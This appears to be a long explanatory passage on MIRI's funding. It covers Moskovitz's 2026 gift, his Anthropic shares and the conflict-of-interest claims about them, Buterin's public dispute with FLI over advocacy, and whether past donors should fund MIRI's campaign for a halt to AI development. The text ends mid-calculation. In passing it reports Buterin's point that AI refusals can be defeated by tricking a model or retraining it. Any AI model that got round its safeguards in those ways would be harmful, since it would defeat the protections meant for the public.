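Oliver Habryka runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong. In 2024 he put MIRI first in a list of organisations that he said could not get money from Open Philanthropy, at least for the work they thought most important. He thought Open Philanthropy now avoided people who might say strange or controversial things in public, because Moskovitz did not want to be associated with them.

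Habryka labelled this account as speculation, though he was confident about the broad pattern. He had dealt with Open Philanthropy's staff for years and knew firsthand that the organization had stopped funding all of Lightcone's work except LessWrong. That experience also gave him a grievance. His claim about MIRI was conjecture, because he cited no application that Open Philanthropy had rejected. MIRI may not have applied, since it had plenty of money after 2021.

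Moskovitz answered Habryka and other critics in a long online discussion among effective altruists. Habryka had guessed that Moskovitz and Tuna objected to grants that might harm their reputation, or that were "weird" in a way that might burden them in other ways. Moskovitz first called this "basically right", adding that the effective altruism movement bore some of the burden too. He later withdrew the comment because he thought readers had misunderstood it. He had meant to agree with the part about other burdens, but people were treating his whole decision as a matter of public relations.

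Moskovitz called "PR risk" "an unnecessarily narrow mental frame". Controversial grants also used up "energy, attention, stress, political influence", and he had less of these to spare than money. He gave the example of a 2019 grant to a group that later supported a controversial district attorney in San Francisco. The grant was for unrelated work, and Moskovitz had not voted for the man, but local critics blamed him anyway. A public explanation did little to change their minds.

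Moskovitz also felt responsible for what his money did, whether or not anyone criticised him for it. He no longer wanted to see somebody he loathed given a platform, "only to discover I paid for the platform". One onlooker concluded that his main reason was moral disagreement and that reputation mattered less. This was also a guess, but Moskovitz's own writing gave it some support.

Moskovitz partly confirmed Habryka's complaint that Good Ventures was excluding people because of their associations, and not just ending its funding for certain subjects. He said he had first tried to make finer distinctions, but could not tell in advance which grants would lead to outcomes he disliked. He also suggested that the rationality community, the circle around LessWrong, should look for funders who believed more in its way of doing things. Readers could easily take this to include MIRI, since Yudkowsky's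 writing had helped create that community, but Moskovitz did not say so.

Moskovitz and Habryka agreed that the field needed more large donors. Moskovitz wanted them to share the work of making, explaining and defending decisions as well as the cost, and said he would even be happy to leave Open Philanthropy's board. Habryka had spent years on projects meant to bring in such donors, and he complained that Open Philanthropy had discouraged them. Moskovitz accepted "a good deal of responsibility" for the lost time.

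Muehlhauser wrote that most guesses he had come across about why Open Philanthropy declined to fund something were wrong. Unlike most of the people guessing, he knew the reasons for many of these decisions, but he was also defending his employer, and he did not say which guesses were wrong or discuss MIRI. Habryka had also claimed that Good Ventures had turned away from right-of-centre policy work. Muehlhauser confirmed a milder version, that Good Ventures had said it was not the right funder for some kinds of this work.

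The lack of grants to MIRI may also have a simpler explanation. Muehlhauser said that most of Open Philanthropy's spending on AI risk had gone to developing talent and producing basic knowledge rather than to advocating specific interventions. MIRI's campaign advocates a very specific intervention. A person familiar with AI policy made a stronger allegation. This person claimed to have seen Open Philanthropy try to block or restrain people who wanted to explain the risks bluntly to policymakers, though less so over time, but named no cases that others could check.

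Moskovitz's reasons help explain what he did next. A donor who mainly feared bad publicity would be unlikely to put his name to a campaign to halt AI development, but one who wanted to pay only for things he believed in might do so once he was convinced.

### Two gifts in early 2026

In January 2026 a donor who remains anonymous contacted MIRI and offered $2.9 million to complete its December fundraiser, which had fallen well short of its $6 million goal. MIRI had by then counted just over $1.6 million from donors and expected about the same from SFF, so the offer was slightly more than the shortfall.

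Moskovitz's $10 million gift arrived shortly afterwards, when MIRI already had what it had asked for, and took MIRI far beyond the fundraiser's stretch target of $10 million.

In its announcement, MIRI thanked Moskovitz but gave no reason for the gift. It did not say whether he gave the money personally, through Good Ventures or in some other way, and it mentioned no conditions. Moskovitz does not appear to have explained the gift publicly either.

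The gift probably did not come through Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), because other grants account for almost all of the total that MIRI listed for it in April 2026. The same list does not name Moskovitz, though he may have chosen not to appear, or the list may have been out of date. If Good Ventures paid, its 2026 tax return should eventually show the grant, because American private foundations have to list their grants.

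Knowing whether Coefficient Giving recommended the gift would help show who had assessed MIRI. A recommendation would mean that its staff had looked at the advocacy and thought it worth $10 million, while a personal gift might rest on Moskovitz's judgment alone. Without evidence of a recommendation, other donors have little reason to treat the gift as an institutional endorsement.

The closest thing to a published motive came ten months later. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) quotes a *New York Times* article about Moskovitz, which reported that he had repeatedly said on social media that he worried AI was advancing too quickly for society to control. MIRI has the same worry, but many people who share it do not want a halt. Moskovitz had also said in 2024 that AI safety deserved more of his attention and other resources. That makes a large gift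 in this field less surprising, but it does not explain why he chose MIRI.

The gift is hard to reconcile with the idea that Moskovitz would never let anyone associate him with MIRI, but it does not show that Habryka was wrong about 2024. Moskovitz may have changed his mind as AI advanced, or found MIRI's advocacy more convincing than its research. He may also never have objected to MIRI.

### How concentrated MIRI's funding became

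MIRI raised about $16.3 million between the start of the December fundraiser and the spring of 2026. The last column of the table shows how long each sum would last at MIRI's planned spending of $8 million a year.

| Source | Amount ($m) | Share of total | Months of planned spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dustin Moskovitz | 10.0 | 61% | 15.0 |
| Anonymous donor | 2.9 | 18% | 4.4 |
| SFF match | 1.6 | 10% | 2.4 |
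| About 350 other donors | 1.8 | 11% | 2.7 |
| **Total** | **16.3** | **100%** | **24.5** |

Moskovitz gave more than five times as much as the 350 donors combined, so the total mostly reflects one man's opinion of MIRI's advocacy.

MIRI said that all this money had roughly tripled its reserves, which seems slightly generous. Before the fundraiser it had expected to end 2025 with about $10 million, and adding $16.3 million would bring that to about $26.3 million, or 2.6 times as much. The total is similar if we start from the audited accounts, which show net assets of $12.37 million at the end of 2025. That already included at least some of the December donations, and the two large gifts would raise it to about $25.3 million. Either total would last a little over three years at $8 million a year.

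Without Moskovitz's gift, MIRI would have had around $16 million, which is the two years of reserves it aims for. The gift gave MIRI room to grow. Even if it spent $10 million a year, its reserves would last about two and a half years.

MIRI had depended on Moskovitz's fortune before, when it expected Open Philanthropy's grants to cover about 60% of its budgets for 2020 and 2021. The 61% in the table is a share of the money raised in a few months, so it is not directly comparable to that 60%. If MIRI spreads the $10 million over three years, the gift will cover about 42% of an $8 million annual budget.

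When Berger announced Good Ventures' withdrawals in 2024, he warned that the organisations concerned were taking a structural risk by relying so heavily on one funder. MIRI will probably not face that risk until its reserves run down, when it will need another very large gift or far more from its other donors than they gave in December 2025. An organisation in this position has a reason to keep its largest donor happy even if he has asked for nothing. That is awkward here because Moskovitz owns a large stake in one of the companies that MIRI wants to stop.

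### The Anthropic shares

Moskovitz was one of Anthropic's earliest investors and served as a board observer, who could attend meetings but not vote. Fortune's *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (2025) reported that he and Tuna had moved a $500 million stake in the company into a nonprofit vehicle. The *New York Times* article that Jacobine quotes said the investment would probably be worth billions when Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026. Moskovitz told the newspaper that he and Tuna had invested "to promote safety". Pollard's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) reported that the listing valued the company at $1.5 trillion.

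A hostile source gave a more exact figure. In a post on X that September, Bass (2026) claimed that the Good Ventures Foundation held more than $7.7 billion of Anthropic stock, up from $500 million about sixteen months earlier, and that this stock made up most of its portfolio. The $500 million matches Fortune's figure and the $7.7 billion is consistent with "billions", but neither of the other reports confirms that figure or the share of the portfolio.

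Bass used these figures to argue that Anthropic's growth pays for warnings about AI. Good Ventures supports groups that test AI models or publicise their dangers, and grows richer as Anthropic does. Bass thinks the warnings make Anthropic's products seem more powerful and create demand for regulation, which will end in regulatory capture, where rules meant to control an industry come to serve its leading companies. Anthropic would then grow further, and Good Ventures would have more money for warnings.

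Bass's main examples were the testing organisation METR and the Tarbell Center, which supports journalism about AI. At least the METR example is open to doubt. Habryka, no defender of Open Philanthropy, wrote in 2024 that METR had mostly tried to avoid Open Philanthropy's money because of conflicts of interest, though METR's funding may have changed since.

Others had attacked the same donors more broadly. Fortune (2025) reported that David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, had called public distrust of AI manufactured. He relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of technology culture who has mapped hundreds of groups that favour strict AI regulation or a moratorium. She traced much of their money to a few donors, including Moskovitz, Tallinn and Buterin, all of whom have given MIRI more than $1 million. By her count, these donors had put more than $1 billion into work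 on extinction risk.

Bull Moose Project's *The $43 Billion Machine* reaches a much larger sum by counting Anthropic's founders, investors and employees as part of the same network. The campaign group says the network has spent $5.9 billion so far and publicly committed another $37.8 billion. These totals cover many causes and are of little use for judging MIRI's funding.

Tallinn's position raises a similar question. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* points out that he led Anthropic's $124 million funding round, is an observer on its board, and is the main funder of SaferAI, which rates AI companies on safety. It accepts that SaferAI's ratings do not look simply friendly to the industry, but it objects to the arrangement, which it compares to an early investor in a drug company paying for the institute that evaluates the drug.

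Tallinn also paid SFF's match for MIRI. He and Moskovitz, both early investors in Anthropic, together provided about 71% of the $16.3 million in new money.

Nobody has published evidence that Moskovitz's gift came from Anthropic shares, and he made it ten months before the shares began trading publicly. Fortune put his and Tuna's wealth at $20 billion, of which $10 million is 0.05 per cent, and he could have paid it from his Facebook money alone. A rise in the value of his Anthropic stake could still make it easier for him to give away other money.

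The regulatory capture argument also fits MIRI poorly because MIRI wants a halt that would bind Anthropic too. Capture works through rules that an established company can meet and its rivals cannot, such as a safety test that Anthropic might easily afford but a start-up could not. Under MIRI's proposed halt, Anthropic could not build a more capable system even if it passed every test. Investors who value the company at $1.5 trillion presumably expect it to keep improving its products, so Moskovitz's stake would probably lose much of its value if MIRI succeeded.

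Bass could answer that MIRI does not have to succeed for Anthropic to benefit. MIRI's warnings might frighten people into accepting milder rules that suit the largest companies. Even a halt might help the leading developers in one respect, if they could keep selling their existing models while newcomers were forbidden to overtake them. But Bass offers no evidence that Moskovitz gave to MIRI to bring about any of these effects. MIRI was also warning about smarter-than-human AI long before Anthropic existed, so Anthropic shares cannot explain why MIRI holds its views, even if they help someone pay to spread them.

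A conflict of interest in the opposite direction seems more plausible. A donor with billions of dollars in Anthropic has a financial reason to prefer warnings that stop short of calling for a halt, and MIRI has a reason to avoid offending him. Moskovitz's interest is weaker if a nonprofit owns his shares, since he cannot keep the profits, but the amount he can give away still depends on those profits. MIRI has shown no obvious sign of softening its message since the gift. It launched its advertising campaign about human extinction in the same month Anthropic went public.

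The shares also affect how much money will be available later. Stan (2026) argues in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on what those companies are worth. Berger expected AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both listed their shares. A fall in the value of those shares would reduce giving.

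Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked how likely the leading AI companies were to lose roughly 80% of their value or revenue within two years, and suspected that Moskovitz and Tallinn were both heavily exposed. One commenter cited a 10% estimate from Anthropic's model Claude but would have guessed higher. Another thought a crash might matter less than it seemed, because safety funding would be worth much less if AI had stalled. MIRI has some protection because it could continue for about three years on the money it already has. But a successful campaign for a halt could cause such a crash and leave MIRI's main donors with less to give.

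In *Anthropic's ownership is like 10% founder*, a commenter who considered a pause the most important goal did not expect Anthropic's biggest donors to fund one. The company's seven co-founders have said they will give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price. As Pollard notes, many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until the spring of 2027, so it is too early to tell how much of this money will go to organisations like MIRI.

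## A donor who objected: Vitalik Buterin and the Future of Life Institute

In March 2026 Vitalik Buterin, who has given MIRI more than $5 million, publicly distanced himself from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a charity that works on catastrophic risks from technology. FLI had raised about $500 million from a gift he made in 2021. Buterin objected that FLI had since made political and cultural campaigning its main method. MIRI also turned to advocacy after accepting his money, though his objections to FLI only partly apply to MIRI.

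### The gift of 2021

Buterin gave away coins he had never asked for. The creators of Shiba Inu (SHIB), a "meme coin" whose price depended mostly on jokes and publicity, sent him half of the supply so that they could advertise him as an owner. When the price soared, he hurried to get rid of the coins before it collapsed. *Vitalik Buterin recounts how shiba inu tokens became a $1 billion AI…* (Malwa, 2026) describes how he phoned his stepmother in Canada and asked her to read out a 78-digit number from his closet that he needed to unlock the coins.

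He sold some of the SHIB for ether and gave $50 million to GiveWell, a charity evaluator. He split the rest equally between FLI and CryptoRelief, a fund for Covid relief in India. Effective altruists had encouraged him to sell and donate his meme coins, according to *How Effective Altruists influenced Vitalik Buterin to donate*.

Nobody knew how much the coins would sell for. The paper value of a holding is the coin's latest price multiplied by the number of coins, but there may be few buyers at that price, so someone selling a large holding may have to accept less. In *Can Shiba Inu coin actually help solve India's COVID-19 crisis?*, McGregor, Lau and Mukherji (2021) put the paper value of the Indian donation, which included other meme coins, at $1.2 billion. Buterin expected FLI to get only $10 million to $25 million for its half of the SHIB.

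FLI got about $500 million, at least twenty times what Buterin expected and more than eight times what MIRI spent from 2010 to 2025. CryptoRelief raised a similar amount and used part of it to support Balvi, Buterin's research initiative. FLI, by contrast, says on its *Finances* page that the gift was "unconditional" and that Buterin has no formal or informal role in its decisions.

Part of the gift serves as an endowment, which FLI says helps guarantee its independence. FLI needed little from other donors. An earlier version of its *Finances* page reports that it spent about $17 million in 2024 and received $85,000 from individual and new donors. Cryptocurrency gifts had let MIRI choose a new strategy before it knew whether donors would fund it, and FLI had the same freedom on a much larger scale.

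FLI was also independent of Buterin, who had given his whole donation at once and could afterwards only try to persuade it. Jaan Tallinn, another donor, has a vote on what FLI does as one of its five directors.

### Buterin's statement

Buterin published his statement on X on 13 March 2026. According to EtherWorld's *Vitalik Addresses Online Claims About His FLI Donation*, he wanted to correct people online who had been treating his donation as a sign that he agreed with FLI's policies. He had already told FLI about his disagreement several times.

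Buterin wrote that in 2021 FLI had shown him a "comprehensive roadmap" for reducing all the major existential risks, including those from biotechnology, nuclear weapons and AI. The roadmap also covered promoting peace and helping people find out the truth when others try to mislead them. Bitcoinist's *Vitalik Buterin's SHIB Gift Backfires?* reports that this plan convinced him to give. FLI later went through what he called "an internal pivot" to cultural and political action as its primary method.

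Buterin's main worry was that large, well-funded political campaigns can have unintended results, such as provoking a backlash or solving a problem in a way that is "both authoritarian and fragile".

Buterin's example was FLI's approach to biological weapons. By his account, FLI mainly wants AI models, and the machines that make biological material, to refuse dangerous requests. He called this very fragile because people can trick a model into answering, or retrain it until it stops refusing. Retraining is easiest with open-source models, which anyone can download and alter, so someone who relies on refusals has a reason to ban open-source AI. He feared the next step would be to help one "good-guy" company dominate the world and stop everyone else from catching up.

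None of these steps necessarily leads to the next. A government could require refusals as one safeguard among several without restricting open-source models. Buterin allowed for this, since he was warning against "putting all your eggs into this strategy". His argument is strongest against a campaign that relies on this strategy alone, and it is less clear that FLI's campaign does.

Buterin also argued that governments usually exempt their national security organisations from rules on dangerous technology, and that these organisations are often a source of the danger, giving leaks from government laboratories as an example. He warned that AI safety would lose the world's trust if people came to see it as a bid for dominance by one company or country, according to MEXC's *Vitalik Buterin explains $500M SHIB donation, distances himself from AI safety lobbying* (2026).

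Buterin would rather build defences and make the designs freely available, an approach he calls d/acc, short for defensive acceleration. MEXC's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI's AI Strategy* (2026) lists air filtration, early detection of pandemics and secure computer hardware among his priorities. He had recently committed about $40 million to such work, less than a tenth of what FLI raised from his coins. Much of that money was for secure hardware.

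He explained the thinking behind d/acc in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity. He argued that people who live on islands are more likely to value freedom and trade, while those on an open steppe have to conquer or be conquered. He hopes defensive technology can make the world more like the islands. For instance, clean indoor air would protect people from an engineered virus no matter who made it, without anyone having to restrict AI models' output.

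Buterin still approved of some of FLI's work. He praised its research on how to stop AI from concentrating power, and a "pro-human" declaration on AI that had won support from conservatives, progressives and libertarians in several parts of the world. He wished FLI well and urged it to be careful. Since the declaration is itself cultural and political action, he cannot be against all advocacy. He seems to accept attempts to build broad agreement but distrust campaigns for controls that some people would impose on others.

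### FLI's case for campaigning

FLI did not immediately respond when CoinDesk, which published Malwa's article, asked for comment. According to Buterin's statement, FLI explained the change by saying that circumstances had changed since 2021. FLI said that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people across most tasks, was approaching fast, and that it had to counter the lobbying budgets of the large AI companies.

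The Future of Life Institute's *2024 Annual Report* (2026) makes a similar case. It says the pace of AI development has confirmed FLI's warnings about relying on companies' voluntary commitments. It also credits FLI's "sustained outreach and advocacy" with real changes in institutions, and says FLI helped shape the European Union's AI law through years of policy work. If voluntary promises do not hold, only binding rules will restrain the companies, and somebody has to argue for those rules against businesses that can spend far more.

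This directly answers Buterin's preference for technical defences, because air filters and secure hardware take years to build and install. A charity that expects dangerous AI sooner than that may prefer to slow the companies down, even if it agrees the defences are worth having. But a badly designed rule is fragile however urgent the need for it, and a rushed campaign may be more likely to produce one.

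It is hard to measure how much FLI changed. By early 2025 its public reputation was largely political. When Filan (2025) interviewed Anthony Aguirre, who leads FLI, Filan introduced the organisation by citing its 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI training and its work on improving the EU law. FLI's spending was more mixed.

| FLI's spending | 2024 (approximate) | 2025 (audited) |
|---|---|---|
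| Total | $17 million | $46.2 million |
| Grants to other organisations | 49% | 58% |
| Media and outreach | 11% | 13% |

Spending on media and outreach roughly tripled, but so did grants to other organisations. These figures leave out the salaries of policy staff, and some of the grants may pay for other groups' campaigns, so the true share for advocacy is probably higher. FLI has also funded research. *An appraisal of the Future of Life Institute*, a post on the EA Forum, thanks it for a community of academic AI safety researchers and for doctoral and postdoctoral fellowships. The fellowships are named after Buterin, which may be one reason people assumed he supported FLI's other activities.

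### What a charity owes a donor who set no conditions

FLI calls the gift unconditional, and Buterin does not seem to dispute this. He could have restricted the money to research but did not. Still, donors who set no conditions usually expect something, and FLI knew what Buterin expected because it had shown him the plan.

Suppose a hospital shows a donor its plans for a children's ward, and she gives $1 million without conditions. A year later an epidemic breaks out, and the hospital spends her money on vaccines. She may be disappointed, but the hospital has not cheated her, because it changed its plan for a reason that arose after the gift. If it had already cancelled the ward when it showed her the plans, it would have deceived her, even though the terms of her gift would have been the same.

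By that test, FLI revised a plan. Buterin said the pivot came after his donation, and FLI also explains it by later events. In the parts of his statement that Malwa and Bitcoinist report, he did not accuse FLI of breaking a promise or ask for his money back.

A charity may still owe a donor something after an honest change of plan. If charities could freely disregard the plans they show donors, careful donors would restrict every gift, and charities would lose the flexibility that makes general support so useful. But leaders who carried on with a plan they no longer believed in, just to please the donor, would waste the money. A reasonable middle position is for the charity to tell the donor about the change, listen to any objections and avoid implying that the donor approves. FLI heard Buterin's objections more than once, and it now states publicly that he has no part in its decisions.

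Buterin thought he was giving at most $25 million to a broad programme. Had he foreseen $500 million, he might have divided the coins among more charities or set conditions, so one could argue that FLI had a particular duty to consult him about the unexpected $475 million. But he gave coins, not a fixed sum. If they had fetched only $1 million, FLI could not have asked him to make up the difference, so it is hard to see why he should have a claim on the gain.

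### How much of this applies to MIRI

MIRI announced no conditions on Buterin's gift of ether in May 2021, so it was as free as FLI to change its plans. The closest known equivalent of FLI's roadmap is MIRI's statement that he was supporting "our research program", which is much vaguer than a plan covering several named risks.

MIRI also seems to have revised a plan rather than broken a promise. There is no sign that it already intended to campaign when Buterin donated. It had by then admitted that its main research project had failed, so its donors had more warning of change than Buterin says he had from FLI. But MIRI changed more than FLI did. About half of its spending in 2025 went to outreach, and it gave up most of its alignment research, whereas FLI had always worked on several risks by several methods.

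Buterin agrees with FLI that advanced AI is dangerous but disputes its methods. In February 2026 he warned that the risk of an "irreversible anti-human outcome" would grow as AI became more powerful, according to ForkLog. In August 2025 he had recommended a book on why even people who love technology may consider superintelligent AI uniquely dangerous, according to Blockchain.News' *Vitalik Buterin Highlights Superintelligent AI Risk* (2025), which does not name the book. We can't infer from either remark what he thinks of a campaign for a halt.

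Buterin's statement about FLI does not show what he thinks of MIRI's advocacy. The accounts by Malwa and Bitcoinist do not mention MIRI. He appears to have made no large gifts to MIRI since 2021, but there are possible explanations other than disapproval. His arguments can still be tested against MIRI's proposals, whatever he would conclude.

Some of Buterin's objections do not apply to MIRI. MIRI does not rely on teaching AI models to refuse dangerous requests, since it doubts that anyone knows how to make a superintelligent system safe. A halt that bound every developer would also be the opposite of helping one trusted company dominate. MIRI has far less money than FLI and spent about a sixth as much in 2025, so "big money pools" describes it less well.

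The point about national security exemptions is much more serious for MIRI, because a halt that let armies and intelligence agencies continue would leave the danger in place and make the work more secret. MIRI's governance researchers study how countries could check that others were keeping to an agreement, for example by monitoring computing power, and such checks would have to cover government facilities as well as companies. A system that could do this would give whoever ran it a great deal of power over computing. This is close to the authoritarian outcome Buterin fears, although the danger would depend on who ran the system and how narrowly they applied it. Open-source developers working on the most capable models would presumably have to stop too.

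MIRI's methods so far look more like the persuasion Buterin praised. In a newsletter, MIRI called its book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* its "major attempt to warn the policy world and the general public". But the book argues for an international halt, which would apply even to people it failed to persuade. A donor who shared Buterin's worries might therefore be happy to fund MIRI's public warnings but reluctant to fund a push to make the halt law.

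That donor would also have to decide whether technical defences could work against superintelligence. Clean air and secure hardware would help against people who use AI to design viruses or break into computers. If MIRI is right, a system far more capable than any human would probably get around these defences, and the only reliable defence would be to stop anyone from building it.

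## Should funders of the research pay for the advocacy?

A donor who paid for MIRI's mathematics has no duty to pay for its campaign. But MIRI now campaigns to prevent the same catastrophe that its research was supposed to prevent, so a past donor has to decide whether the old reasons for giving still apply. The case for continuing has four premises:

1. The donor gave money to lower the risk of human extinction, not to get papers written.
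2. Alignment research is too slow to lower that risk much, whereas a halt might.
3. The judgement and candour that made MIRI worth funding before carry over to its new work.
4. Advocacy is short of money, so another donation would go a long way.

### Do the old reasons still apply?

Open Philanthropy wanted more than papers. It made its 2017 grant as part of a programme on potential risks from advanced AI, and it expected MIRI to use the money for research "and activities" that would reduce those risks. But a donor who wants to lower the risk has a reason to fund whatever lowers it most, which may not be MIRI. If a research group decides that research won't work and recommends advocacy, a donor with the same goal might reasonably fund an organisation that specialises in advocacy instead.

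Some donors also wanted the research itself. MIRI still holds money for Sam Eisenstat's work, for example, and a campaign is not a substitute for that work, however strong the argument about extinction risk.

The claim that research is too slow rests partly on MIRI's own failure, which is good evidence about MIRI's approach but weaker evidence about other approaches. In 2016, Open Philanthropy's advisers doubted that MIRI's research problems had much to do with deep learning. An adviser with that doubt could have expected MIRI to fail and still been hopeful about other researchers. MIRI does not share that hope, because it thinks most of the field either works on side issues or assumes away the hardest parts of the problem.

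MIRI also thinks there is little time. When it polled most of its researchers in late 2023, their median estimate was that artificial general intelligence was nine years away. A short deadline hurts both research and a campaign that needs the major governments to reach an agreement, so the donor is comparing two options that are each unlikely to succeed.

MIRI's judgement and candour are easier to carry over to advocacy. When Open Philanthropy increased its support in 2017, it cited a favourable review of one paper, but also MIRI's thoughtfulness about AI risk, shared values, distinctive perspective and long history in the field, none of which depends on mathematics. MIRI has also been candid when it was against its interests, telling donors that its main project had largely failed and publishing a staff member's dissent alongside its new strategy.

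Michael Dickens, a donor who publishes long analyses of where to donate, gives weight to MIRI's record. In *Where I Am Donating in 2024* (2024), he named MIRI as one of five top candidates, which also included the protest group PauseAI US and the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a Washington advocacy group that closed the following year. In *Where I Am Donating in 2025* (2025), he wrote that MIRI had also been his second choice in 2015, and that liking it for ten years was good evidence he would continue to like it. This is some evidence of steady judgement at MIRI, but Dickens agrees with most of what MIRI says about AI risk, so he was always likely to approve.

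### Reasons to stop, and the replies

Open Philanthropy gave its 2017 grant because MIRI's research had a small but real chance of being extremely valuable. MIRI's supporters can argue that the same reasoning applies to its campaign, since preventing extinction would also be extremely valuable. It does, but a donor would need new evidence that the campaign could succeed, because the case for the 2017 grant was about the research. No political expert is known to have given the campaign the kind of review that persuaded Open Philanthropy in 2017.

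Skill at research is also different from skill at persuasion. When MIRI announced its new strategy, one supporter asked whether people hired for their technical knowledge could do such different work. MIRI has responded by hiring a communications team, so its mathematicians are not doing most of the persuading. There is a little evidence that its leaders can persuade people. The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch group that studies how to communicate these risks, measured the effect of Yudkowsky's *TIME* article on readers and thought the results were fairly good. Dickens thought the launch of MIRI's book went better than he would have predicted a year earlier.

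Persuading readers may be easier than persuading legislators. Jason Green-Lowe (2025), who ran CAIP, reported that congressional staffers tended to stare blankly and end the meeting quickly when CAIP raised a ban or pause on superintelligence research. They invited CAIP back when it proposed mandatory security audits of AI systems. CAIP therefore campaigned for audits, although Green-Lowe thought a global moratorium would probably protect people better if anyone could enforce it.

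This is the most direct evidence against MIRI's approach, but it is from 2025 and earlier. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that by October 2026 Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic nominee for a Senate seat in Michigan, was calling for a ban on superintelligent AI. One candidate is far from a majority in Congress, let alone an international agreement. Still, MIRI has always said that public opinion must shift before governments will act, so staffers' earlier reactions do not settle whether its campaign can work.

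A more serious worry is that failed advocacy can do more harm than failed research, which usually just wastes money. It could tie AI safety to one political party and turn the other against it. It could also help pass a bad law, and Congress rarely repeals laws. A halt could even start a war, because governments might have to threaten force against a country that refused to stop.

In Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* (2020), Luke Muehlhauser used a hypothetical $1 million grant to show how much a risk of harm matters. The grant has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and a 60% chance of doing nothing, so it produces 40 units on average. If a third of the failures instead do 100 units of harm, the average falls to 20, and each unit of benefit costs twice as much. Under its hits-based approach, Open Philanthropy can therefore tolerate wasted grants much more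 easily than harmful ones. Muehlhauser had been unsure whether a grant would do good or harm more often in AI governance than in technical research.

Tristan Williams (2025), a former CAIP researcher, replied to such worries in *And the need for more AIS advocacy work* ("AIS" stands for AI safety). Williams argued that AI was becoming a political issue anyway, and that what mattered was whether careful advocates would reduce polarisation or worsen it. Legislators could also limit the damage from a bad law by making it expire automatically. Research can also do harm, as MIRI recognised when it kept most of its later work private.

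These replies only partly answer the worry. They are most persuasive to a donor who expects disaster if nothing changes, because that donor has less to lose if a campaign goes wrong. Buterin is also worried about advanced AI, but he thought large political campaigns could easily backfire.

It is also hard to tell whether advocacy is working, as MIRI's critics complained in 2025. Research was hard to assess too, and Open Philanthropy's long review in 2016 ended without a firm answer. Advocacy is harder to assess because nobody can observe what Congress would have done without MIRI's book, while a reviewer can at least check a proof. Donors can ask for evidence on smaller questions, such as which messages change people's minds. The AI Safety and Governance Fund has run tests of this kind, and Dickens gave it $10,000 because he expected it to run many tests for little money.

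Finally, controversial advocacy can harm the donor, which was part of the dispute over Moskovitz's giving. A government relations professional commenting on Green-Lowe's appeal said that critics had successfully tied advocacy groups to their funders, increasing the risk for prominent donors, and suggested that small donations might help. Another commenter thought withdrawing money over a few hostile articles was a mistake, since advocates who stay quiet to keep their access may find that nobody listens when they speak up.

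Muehlhauser has said that funding an organisation does not mean endorsing everything it does. That defence is stronger for research than for a campaign with a single demand. A funder could easily pay for a paper on logical induction without agreeing with Yudkowsky about politics, but would find it much harder to fund a campaign to halt AI while claiming not to endorse a halt.

A donor who thinks the halt itself is a bad idea should stop giving, however good the research was, and none of the arguments for continuing answers that objection. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) gives the same advice about all policy advocacy, although he served on the panel that recommended most of MIRI's SFF money that year.

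### Two donors with different estimates

For donors who don't object to a halt in principle, the answer depends largely on two estimates. One is the chance that researchers will solve alignment in time without a halt. The other is the chance that a grant for advocacy will bring about a halt that would not otherwise have happened. A halt only saves the world if alignment would have failed without it, so the benefit of the grant is roughly:

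chance that the grant brings about a halt × chance that alignment would otherwise fail

In a purely illustrative example, Carla and David each have $10 million, which would cut the risk of extinction by 2 in 10,000 if spent on something other than advocacy. Carla shares MIRI's view and thinks alignment has only a 5% chance of succeeding without a halt. She thinks $10 million for advocacy has a 10 in 10,000 chance of bringing about a halt. By her estimates, the grant would therefore cut the risk by 10 × 0.95, or 9.5 in 10,000, nearly five times as much as the alternative.

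David gives alignment a 90% chance of success and thinks the grant has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a halt. By his estimates, the grant would cut the risk by 0.1 in 10,000, a twentieth as much as the alternative would. The table also shows the results for someone who agrees with Carla on one estimate and David on the other.

| Reduction in extinction risk, per 10,000 | Grant has a 10 in 10,000 chance of bringing about a halt | Grant has a 1 in 10,000 chance |
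|---|---|---|
| Alignment has a 5% chance without a halt | 9.5 | 0.95 |
| Alignment has a 90% chance without a halt | 1.0 | 0.1 |

Advocacy beats the alternative only in the top left cell. A donor can agree with MIRI that alignment research will probably fail and still be right to refuse to fund the campaign, because it looks hopeless too. Advocacy is the better choice for Carla only if she thinks the grant has at least about a 2 in 10,000 chance of causing a halt, while David would need 20 in 10,000.

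But a donor does not have to be as pessimistic as MIRI. Someone who gives alignment an even chance would need only 4 in 10,000. Dickens, who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at around 50%, favours a global ban because he thinks every other plan is worse. He also wrote that nobody had done a great job of explaining why people less pessimistic than MIRI should want a pause. Part of the explanation is that, by this calculation, a donor who gives alignment an even chance still gets more than half the benefit that Carla does.

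A risk of backfiring changes the result too. If Carla thinks there is also a 5 in 10,000 chance that the campaign will prevent a halt that would otherwise have happened, the benefit falls to 4.75 in 10,000, which is still better than the alternative. If that chance is 8 in 10,000, the benefit falls to 1.9, and she should choose the alternative.

The calculation assumes that any halt would last and would always prevent extinction, so it overstates the value of advocacy. The larger problem is that nobody can measure whether a campaign's chance of bringing about a halt is 10 in 10,000 or 1 in 10,000, and that difference alone is enough to reverse Carla's decision. Open Philanthropy's old assessments of MIRI's papers do not help estimate that chance.

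### How much a charity can lobby

US tax law also affects what a donor to MIRI can pay for. MIRI is a 501(c)(3) charity, so donors can deduct their gifts. By default, lobbying must not be a "substantial part" of such a charity's activities. The IRS judges this from all the circumstances, including how much money and staff time the charity spends on lobbying, so the exact limit is unclear.

A charity can choose a clearer rule instead, known as the 501(h) election, by filing a one-page form. The limit then depends on its total spending, according to the IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity*. For a charity that spends between $1.5 million and $17 million a year, the limit is $225,000 plus 5% of everything above $1.5 million. With MIRI's planned budget of $8 million, that comes to:

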